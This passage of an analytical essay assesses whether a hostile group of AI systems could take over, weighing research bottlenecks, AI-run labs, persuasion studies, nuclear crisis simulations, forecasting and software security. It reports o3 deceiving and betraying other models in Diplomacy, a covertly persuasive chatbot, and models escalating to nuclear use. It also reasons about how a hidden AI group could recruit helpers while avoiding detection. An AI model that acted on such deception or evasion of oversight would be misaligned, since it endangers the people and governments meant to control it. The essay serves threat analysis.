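At a hundred times human speed, the thinking would take about a month. More speed could save only that month, while removing half of the tests would save six months. Past a certain point, a group of AI specialists should care much more about avoiding tests than about thinking faster.

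The time saved depends heavily on what fraction of the work is tests and construction. If these took eight of the ten years, the programme would still take eight years even with infinitely fast thinking. The first atomic bomb project was much closer to this case than to the one in the table, because it had to build production plants.

Amdahl's law limits how soon one project can finish, but not how many projects can run at once. Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or see inside cells, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks many more talented researchers could make them ten or more times as often, because most of the discoveries don't depend on one another. His best example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists had known about since the 1980s but took another 25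 years to realise they could use to edit genes. Much of that delay was apparently spent waiting for an idea, and faster thinking could have shortened it. But the example benefits from hindsight, because ideas that looked just as good and then failed in the laboratory are much less famous.

### Bottlenecks in AI research

AI research needs no chemicals or animals, so it should be one of the easier kinds of research to speed up. OpenAI's agents have improved quickly at it, but not evenly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's November estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

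| Task | Earlier in 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August–October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | – | 25% (August–October) |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so part of the improvement could come from better delegation. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the average researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop".

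The gap between 79% and 25% matters because of Amdahl's law. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It names computing power as another limit.

METR has tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check these findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*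 (2026) relied on.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's own share below half. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that this extra computing power deserves much of the credit. He uses a simple model in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

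Under this formula, with the same computing power, ten times as much research labour produces about 3.5 times as much progress, and a hundred times as much labour about 13 times. Unlike Amdahl's law, the formula has no ceiling, so it implies that a large enough group could make up for any shortage of computers. That may be roughly right for moderate shortages, where researchers can choose their experiments more carefully, but it can't be true at the extreme, because researchers with no computers couldn't test anything.

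### What AI-run laboratories have done

A computer can check a proof almost for free. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that in medicine each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. AI-run laboratories try to narrow this difference by having robots carry out experiments that an AI has designed.

One of the largest trials connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston. GPT-5 had to find a cheaper way to make a standard test protein without living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that GPT-5 tested 29,527 different mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best one cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

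GPT-5 depended on people more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Staff loaded and unloaded supplies, fixed problems with ingredients that the robots were measuring badly, and bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had requested, though most of the enzymes it requested were not for sale. Between the third and fourth rounds, they also improved the DNA and cell extract used in every mixture, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record.

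Each mixture had to sit for about 20 hours, though the time sometimes varied when the equipment was busy. If every plate in a round had gone in at once, six rounds of waiting would have taken five days. The chemistry therefore required much less than six months, and a better-equipped laboratory with reliable ingredients could presumably have finished far sooner.

The University of California, Berkeley, helps run another well-known robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, which makes new materials. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that it works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the lab stops, and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so the robots could start it.

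Speed also made it easier to make mistakes. *LAP* (2026), a paper on connecting AI agents to laboratory instruments, says that the A-Lab, in its best-known result, made 36 of 57 target compounds in 17 days without supervision. According to Sisson, the 2023 paper announcing this result needed a correction after other scientists questioned whether the materials were new.

Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes a robot scientist that picks its own questions about yeast, recommends experiments and learns from the results. These are real achievements, but each laboratory does narrow work with equipment that people chose and installed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that such work does not yet amount to "an unattended general scientist".

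### How long buildings take

Factories and power stations usually take much longer than experiments, but the range is enormous:

| Project | Time from start of construction to first use |
|---|---|
| xAI's first Colossus data centre, Memphis | About four months |
| Tesla's car factory, Shanghai | Just under a year |
| TSMC's first chip plant, Arizona | About three and a half years |
| Vogtle 3 nuclear reactor, Georgia | About ten years |

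The two fast projects had advantages that a hostile group might lack. xAI moved into an existing factory building and brought in portable gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. Tesla already knew how to build cars and had the local government's support. A robot factory might resemble Tesla's more than TSMC's, since it would mostly assemble motors, metal parts and electronics. It would still need suppliers of chips and batteries.

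The reactor at Vogtle took ten years to build, longer than physics required. Much of the delay came from design changes, faulty work and contractors in financial trouble, which better planners might have avoided. AI specialists could plausibly build at the speed of the best human projects, and perhaps somewhat faster. But they couldn't build a chip plant in a week, because the most advanced plants need machines that only one company makes, in limited numbers.

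### Reed's argument about feedback

So far, the objection has been that AI systems would know what to do and have to wait to do it. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that they wouldn't know what to do. If he is right, Patel's expectation that faster AI research will soon lead to experts in every field is mistaken. Reed's reasoning has four steps:

1. AI systems become good at what they can practise. They outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam long before they could do a lawyer's job.
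2. For most jobs, AI companies have writing about the work but no record of people doing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.
3. A model that learns more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples.
4. Simulation can't supply the missing examples. AI systems in a data centre can't tell whether a simulation is accurate if they have never dealt with the real thing, and some of the information doesn't exist until real customers or voters respond.

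An isolated group of AI researchers would therefore keep improving at its own tests without getting much better at anything else. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. He points to SWE-bench, a programming test where the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

He also draws on his experience of Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He rarely gets to play, so he spends weeks planning his strategy, but the plan is useless about five minutes into the game. He expects a superintelligence that has spent a year improving itself in a data centre to fare similarly in the real world.

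The argument is strongest for diplomacy and strategy, where success depends on how particular people react. But Leela learned to beat humans mostly by playing against imitations of them, so simulated opponents can sometimes replace real ones, though governments are far harder to imitate than chess players.

Reed's conclusion also applies only to AI systems cut off from the world. Companies already sell AI to businesses and the public, and Reed thinks such use will provide the missing experience. A hostile group that emerged from widely used systems might have had years of practice at negotiating, managing people and running companies, if its developers had trained it on the results. Reed claims that superintelligence will come later and more publicly than many people expect, not that it is impossible. He would like this to be true, and he tells readers to discount his argument accordingly.

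### Ways round the wait

Simulation is already useful for catching practical mistakes. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a robotic laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, with more than 80 major instruments, that simulates each experiment and checks it for hazards before running it. Google has built a similar system for a liquid-handling robot. But *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Google's system wrongly identified a molecule as an improvement. Only a comparison experiment revealed that the molecule didn't recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round.

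Choosing experiments more carefully can save a lot of time. *The convergent laboratory* describes a search for a better catalyst that took 5 weeks instead of an estimated 60, partly because chemists corrected the AI's assumptions about how the reaction worked. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, propose saving more time by substituting cheap measurements for expensive ones. For example, a quick hardness test can predict how much force a metal part will withstand, unless the part has hidden holes. Their AI would use the expensive test only when its prediction was uncertain.

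AI systems don't always learn from the results, however. Hur and Lee cite a 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues, who secretly shuffled the experimental results they gave to several AI agents. The agents often chose the same experiments as before, which suggests they were relying on what they already believed. Newer models may do better, but an agent with this fault would gain nothing from a faster laboratory.

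Running many experiments at once helps too. The Ginkgo trial used 480 plates, which would have taken 400 days to run one after another at 20 hours each. More robots could have made each round larger, which might have reduced the number of rounds. They couldn't have removed the need for successive rounds, because GPT-5 needed the results of one to design the next. Extra researchers face a similar limit, in addition to the diminishing returns already seen in mathematics.

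A group of AI specialists wouldn't necessarily need its own robots or laboratories. Amodei points out that an AI could tell people which experiments to run, as a professor tells graduate students. It could also rent equipment. *LAP* describes the Emerald Cloud Lab, where robots carry out experiments that customers submit through software. Renting is probably the quickest way around the lack of a body, and it would work today for many ordinary purposes. But the owners of rented equipment can inspect and refuse requests. Laboratories also store their data and instructions in incompatible formats, so an AI that could operate one couldn't automatically operate the rest.

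The most ambitious reply is that robots could build more robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9% more than the year before. At that growth rate, reaching a billion would take about 62 years. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued in their 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion* that fully automated factories could reproduce themselves about once a year with existing physical technology. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would pass a billion in less than eight years, or in about four if it doubled every six months.

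These are calculations about what might be possible, and nobody has built a factory that can reproduce itself without people. The new robots would need mines, power stations and chip plants that grew just as fast, and the slowest of these would limit how fast robots could multiply, as in Amdahl's law. Even so, exponential growth weakens any long-term argument that relies on a shortage of robots. That argument is much stronger for the first few years, when there would be few robots and people could still switch them off.

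### Delaying a group and stopping it

Amdahl's law limits how fast a project can go, but it doesn't prevent the project from finishing. People on both sides of this debate tend to confuse delaying a group of AI specialists with defeating it. Even with infinitely fast thinking and half the tests, the programme in the table takes at least 18 months, but it is then complete. To show that physical limits would stop the specialists, a critic would have to identify something the group needed and could never get, such as fuel that only its enemies controlled or a result that the laws of physics ruled out.

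Supporters of the many-geniuses argument often make the opposite mistake. They show that each limit has a workaround and treat the limits as unimportant, although the workarounds also take time. The delay in the 18-month programme would be enough to defeat the group if a government could discover the programme and shut it down within a year, but it would make no difference if the government needed two years or didn't notice until the factory was working. The group would also depend on suppliers, landlords and workers throughout that time, and suspicion from any one of them could end the project.

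## AI in persuasion, diplomacy and crisis games

A group of AI specialists that depends on suppliers, landlords and workers has to win and keep their cooperation, perhaps for years. Some computer scientists have doubted that greater intelligence would help much with this, including Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who wrote about long-term strategy in 2022, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who made predictions about forecasting and persuasion in 2025. Experiments have since tested some of their predictions.

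### Why extra skill might stop helping

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, accept for the sake of argument that AI will far outperform humans in many fields and that some AI systems will have long-term goals. They still doubt that such a system could take control:

1. Events that involve many people are roughly chaotic, so small differences grow until nobody can predict the result.
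2. A sophisticated forecaster therefore beats a simple one by a wide margin at short range, as in weather forecasting, but further ahead both do about as well as a rule of thumb.
3. Extra skill helps most with work that people can judge as soon as it is finished, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. It helps much less with a strategy that takes years to play out.
4. Humans can use AI systems that do the first kind of work. A hostile AI with long-term goals would have to beat humans who have that help.

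A simple calculation shows how quickly the benefit of skill runs out in a chaotic system. If the error in a forecast doubles every *D* months, the forecast stays useful for

*H* = *D* × log₂(*E* ÷ *e*)

months, where *e* is the error at the start and *E* is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. If errors double every month, information that is ten times more accurate adds 3.3 months. Information that is a thousand times more accurate adds only 10.

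Long plans are also hard to learn. If every step has a 1% chance of ruining the plan, a plan with 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and one with 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. A system that learned only from final results would have almost no successful 1,000-step plans to learn from.

Barak and Edelman also argue that societies don't choose their leaders for intellect. They cite the average scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests:

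| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

If fast information processing were the key to leadership, they reason, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the mean. No occupation could have averaged that on this test, because its top score of 9 is only two standard deviations above the mean. The leaders still score well below 9, and below the doctors. But chief executives of larger companies score higher, which suggests that intellect helps somewhat. The table also can't show how much better a given mayor would do with a sharper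 mind, since voters choose mayors for many reasons besides intellect.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other made up entirely of AI. They expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage. Chess, which they mention in a footnote, is a discouraging precedent. Teams of a human and an engine used to beat engines alone, but the engines became so strong that the human presumably added nothing. They would answer that business and politics are far less predictable than chess.

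### What Narayanan and Kapoor predicted

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with people who use AI, as Barak and Edelman do. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools.

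They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". With this wording, the prediction could hold even if AI is much better than people at changing opinions, selling things or raising money for charity. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. So far, the evidence doesn't clearly refute either prediction.

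### AI against the best forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares its professional forecasters with AI bots. In the latest results, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better, because two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time.

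| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals (0 = equal) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, although humans took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Having more bots didn't make up for their weaker individual performance, since a team of all 274 scored 12 points worse than the professionals.

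The second main comparison is ForecastBench, which tests AI against superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. It uses Brier scores, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

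A serious weakness of that comparison is that the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of questions they never saw. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed measurement of human skill. Dominus (2026) also notes in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on questions from prediction markets. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than that price, and none clearly beat it. Good forecasts on these questions may therefore depend heavily on market prices, which a hostile group's opponents could also see.

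Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction therefore still stands, but it may not for much longer, since the bots went from 20 points behind to level in about a year. In 2025, de Neufville thought the best models couldn't compete with the best humans, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he thinks they are close, though he also works with a company that sells AI forecasts. He attributes their success mainly to the amount of research they can do, since a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. One system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia.

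Forecasting tournaments measure only part of what a strategist needs. De Neufville points out that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change it, as well as how likely it is. A strategist also has to predict the effects of actions that nobody has taken yet, whereas tournament questions are mostly about events the forecaster can't influence. And predictions by a model released in 2026 have had only months to be tested, so tournament scores can't show whether AI predicts better than humans several years ahead.

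### Debate champions and canvassers

The evidence that AI outperforms humans is much clearer for persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

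The researchers gave the human experts every encouragement. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still changed people's minds more:

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
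|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching narrowed the gap, but none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

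The AI's lead came from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

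This means the AI was about as good as the best humans at choosing what to say and far better at saying a lot of it. Its advantage falls mainly under step 2 of the many-geniuses argument, numbers and speed. That advantage is still formidable against one person reading a screen, but it would probably matter less against a foreign ministry that could spend a month checking the claims.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because giving part of an unexpected pound to a good cause is hardly acting against one's own interests.

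The results from Hackenburg and colleagues count against Barak and Edelman, who were sceptical that AI would be especially good at manipulating people. They compared the task to persuading a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. But changing someone's opinion about policy is easier than the tasks in Barak and Edelman's comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting to stop the human persuaders from using AI text, so the experiment didn't include the AI-assisted humans whom Barak and Edelman consider the real competitors.

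When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. An AI that needed someone's help for years would have to keep persuading them.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

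People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when an AI hides its purpose during everyday use. They built a chatbot, gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it, and then split them into three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single openly persuasive conversation.

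The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Expressed as a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the effects were 21 percentage points for the open conversation and 1 point for the covert argument, too small to distinguish from no effect.

Part of the problem was that the chatbot rarely found an opening to bring up basic income. Although the researchers had chosen a topic that touches on jobs, money and AI, and later added news stories and suggested questions to encourage economic discussion, the chatbot raised it in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned. Allowing for this roughly doubles the estimated effect, to 0.068 standard deviations, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave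 the chatbot more openings had over twice as many conversations in which it tried to persuade them, but their views didn't change more than other people's.

Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it. Arguing more forcefully would probably have worked better but been easier to detect. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the instruction restrained and didn't train the model specifically to persuade, so a determined company or AI might achieve more.

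*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports survey experiments with 19,145 people in which AI models that argued openly for a position were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But a hostile group could hardly argue openly for its real aim.

The group might not need to change public opinion, though. A landlord who rents out a warehouse doesn't have to support an AI takeover, and the group could pay a normal rent and give an innocent reason. Asking for anything suspicious is much riskier. Millions of copies could approach more people and find more who are willing to help, but the search would be harder to keep secret. Suppose that the copies ask a million people for an illegal favour and one in a thousand agrees. The group gains 1,000 helpers, but if only one in 10,000 of the 999,000 people who refuse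 reports the request, the police receive about 100 reports.

### Allies whose interests conflict

Persuading a stranger to change an opinion is also very different from keeping an ally. The participants in these experiments had little to lose, heard from only one side at a time, and never had to deal with the AI again. A government allied with a group of AI specialists would have its own aims, rivals offering it better terms, and years to check whether the group kept its promises.

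Game theorists have a simple model of when such an ally stays loyal. Suppose that loyalty is worth *c* a year, betrayal brings *b* in the first year, and each year after a betrayal is worth *p*. If the ally values next year's gains at a fraction *δ* (delta) of this year's, loyalty pays when

*δ* ≥ (*b* − *c*) ÷ (*b* − *p*)

If *c* is 3, *b* is 5 and *p* is 1, *δ* has to be at least 0.5. An ally that sees only a 40% chance of the AI still needing it next year has a *δ* of at most 0.4, so it does better to betray the AI now. Clever diplomats can change what the ally believes about these numbers for a while, but they have to deliver something, such as weapons, money or protection, to change the numbers themselves. Bismarck faced the same limit, since no amount of skill could permanently reconcile Russia's and Austria-Hungary's aims in the Balkans.

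AI systems do well in games that include some of these conflicts. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of pre-First World War Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously, so anyone can break a promise. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 games online against 82 people. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. Cicero combined a language model with a separate planner that predicted the other players' moves.

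By 2025, general-purpose language models could also play Diplomacy. Alex Duffy of the media company Every had them compete against one another, and OpenAI's o3 stood out for its deceptions. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning until o3 lured away Gemini's ally, Claude Opus 4, by promising a four-way draw that the rules didn't allow. Then o3 betrayed Claude and won. A real state that did this would find its next ally harder to recruit, but a player's reputation doesn't carry over to a new game. The game also shows AI systems from different companies working against one another, as any group without a common purpose might.

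Negotiation experiments suggest that ruthlessness isn't always the best approach. Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another more than 180,000 times. Dominant negotiators were especially good at claiming a large share for themselves, but warmth was associated with better results on all the main measures. The researchers also found tactics specific to AI, such as hiding instructions in a message to manipulate the other model. This tactic wouldn't work on human governments, but it might work on their AI advisers.

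### Nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models could choose anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They reasoned carefully about what the other side believed and sometimes signalled one intention while planning another.

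The models also used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever gave in or withdrew, even when it was losing badly. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked a stronger response more often than they led to compliance. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply as a deadline approached.

These results make AI look dangerous rather than diplomatically brilliant. A strategist whose threats mostly lead to counter-threats isn't achieving its goals, and two such opponents can easily destroy each other. A hostile AI that really never backed down would also be a problem for humans, because deterrence only works on an opponent that will back down. But the models may have detected that nobody would die, and they had a contest to win. Developers have since replaced all three models, and a model's behavior in such a game may depend heavily on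 its instructions.

### Strategy over years

Even perfect play in these games would be weak evidence of skill at multi-year strategy. A game of Diplomacy covers several years of imaginary history, but its players always know who their opponents are, what moves they can make and what counts as winning. They don't have to build a factory, keep thousands of employees quiet, or notice that the contest itself has changed. A researcher can repeat a crisis game 21 times in different conditions, but properly testing a ten-year strategy would take ten years, and by then the model would be long out of date.

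Barak and Edelman are therefore right that there is little evidence for superhuman long-term strategy, but their chaos argument proves less than they suggest, because unpredictability affects everyone. A strategist doesn't have to foresee events ten years ahead, as long as it can forecast a little better than its opponents and change its plans faster when it is wrong. Bismarck, for example, improvised much of German unification and still outmanoeuvred his rivals. In the earlier calculation, ten times better information added only 3.3 months of foresight, but a government that saw a crisis coming that much earlier than its rivals would be in an excellent position.

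Small advantages can also add up. A side with a 55% chance of winning each of 100 independent contests has about an 82% chance of winning more than half of them. Barak and Edelman cite the Swedish test scores as evidence that leadership needs no great intellect. The same scores imply that a hostile AI's opponents would often be people of fairly ordinary ability, and a typical cabinet would be much easier to beat than ten of the world's best forecasters.

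Better forecasts only help if opponents don't have them too. The systems that have caught up with the top human forecasters are commercial products or use commercially available models, so a government could consult them as easily as a hostile group could. An AI's forecasts would give it an advantage only if they were better than those of a cabinet with good AI advisers. If the cabinet ignored its advisers, the failure would be due more to politics than to a lack of intelligence.

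Bad luck is also more dangerous for a group that has to stay hidden, because losing a single contest could expose it even if it wins most of them. If the group has a 10% chance of discovery each year, it has a 59% chance of lasting five years and a 35% chance of lasting ten. Better planning could lower the yearly risk, but some of it would come from accidents that nobody could have predicted, such as an employee looking inside a locked room.

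## How opponents could answer: software defence, deterrence and rival AI systems

People who discover a hostile group of AI systems could respond by repairing the software the group would try to break into, threatening to destroy something it needs, or turning other AI systems against it. The last step of the many-geniuses argument holds that they would fail to act in time.

### Software flaws in 2026

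Both attackers and defenders of software already use AI. Researchers look for flaws that would let an intruder steal data or take over a computer, and the software's makers then publish a patch, an update that removes the flaw. By mid-November 2026, the year's total of newly recorded flaws had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. Loupia (2026) takes this count, in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, from the security company VulnCheck, which thinks researchers found most of these flaws with AI's help.

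Attackers have exploited few of the year's recorded software flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports VulnCheck's estimate that they have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%, and that this share has stayed stable. Because the total has doubled, a stable share still means about twice as many exploited flaws. Researchers at Cisco Talos found slower growth. They counted 105% more recorded flaws than a year earlier, but only 37% more additions to the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

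The 1.4% figure is a rough guide at best. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, deliberately avoids dividing one count by the other. More organisations can now register flaws, which raises the total even if software has not become less secure.

Microsoft's monthly patches show how sudden the change was. Until June 2026, the company fixed about 100 flaws a month:

| Month (2026) | Flaws fixed | Already exploited |
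|---|---|---|
| September | 975 | 3 |
| October | 1,415 | 1 |
| November | 1,093 | 1 |

Microsoft's October 2026 patches fixed more flaws than the company had fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft credits large language models with finding so many. By November, the company had fixed more than 5,100 flaws that year, according to *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026).

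Few software makers have Microsoft's staff. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models so they can find flaws in important software. It also keeps a public ledger of the flaws it finds in open-source projects, many of which depend on a few volunteers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the state of the ledger on 2 November. Anthropic had found 37,966 possible flaws and listed 7,349 of them:

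| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Fixed | 217 |

The gap between findings and fixes was growing. VulnCheck calculates in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes.

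These numbers understate how much Glasswing has fixed. Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that the ledger leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Anthropic had also confirmed 629 patches by the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). But that is still only about an eighth of the 5,087 flaws it had identified in open-source projects by then.

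Most of the delay comes from human checking. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) called this the bottleneck, since the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Anthropic now lets maintainers do more of the checking themselves. Of 34 Anthropic reports on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had yet to assess nine. This is another example of Amdahl's law, because faster searching has mainly lengthened the queue for checking.

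### When both sides have AI

The *offence-defence balance* describes whether an advance helps attackers or defenders more. AI that finds software flaws could shift the balance either way, because defenders can patch the same flaws that attackers would exploit.

Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and the best AI available to both sides finds 90 of them. If the defenders search first and everyone installs the patches, attackers who use the same AI find nothing, because it can't detect the ten flaws that remain. Now suppose the attackers have a better AI that finds 99 flaws, including the 90 that the defenders patched. They can break in through any one of the other nine.

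In this example, the attackers' lead matters far more than how good AI is in general. When the two sides are equal, better AI can favour the defenders, because old software contains a limited number of flaws. The Talos researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through existing code. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger suggest that different searchers often find the same flaws. VulnCheck warned in September that the longer a finding waited, the more likely it was that someone else would find and fix it first.

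But the example assumes that everyone installs the patches. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how states should handle advanced AI, argues that attackers have the advantage against power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. Some of these systems can't stop running for an update, and others use software whose maker has gone out of business, so known flaws can remain for years or decades. If 95% of 1,000 utilities install a patch promptly, an attacker can still target the other 50.

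Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to work out what the flaw was. Greig (2026), a news story about research by Google's security team, describes a case from February in which an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups had joined in within a week. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI to exploit disclosed flaws than to discover new ones. VulnCheck found that, among flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from publication to first use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

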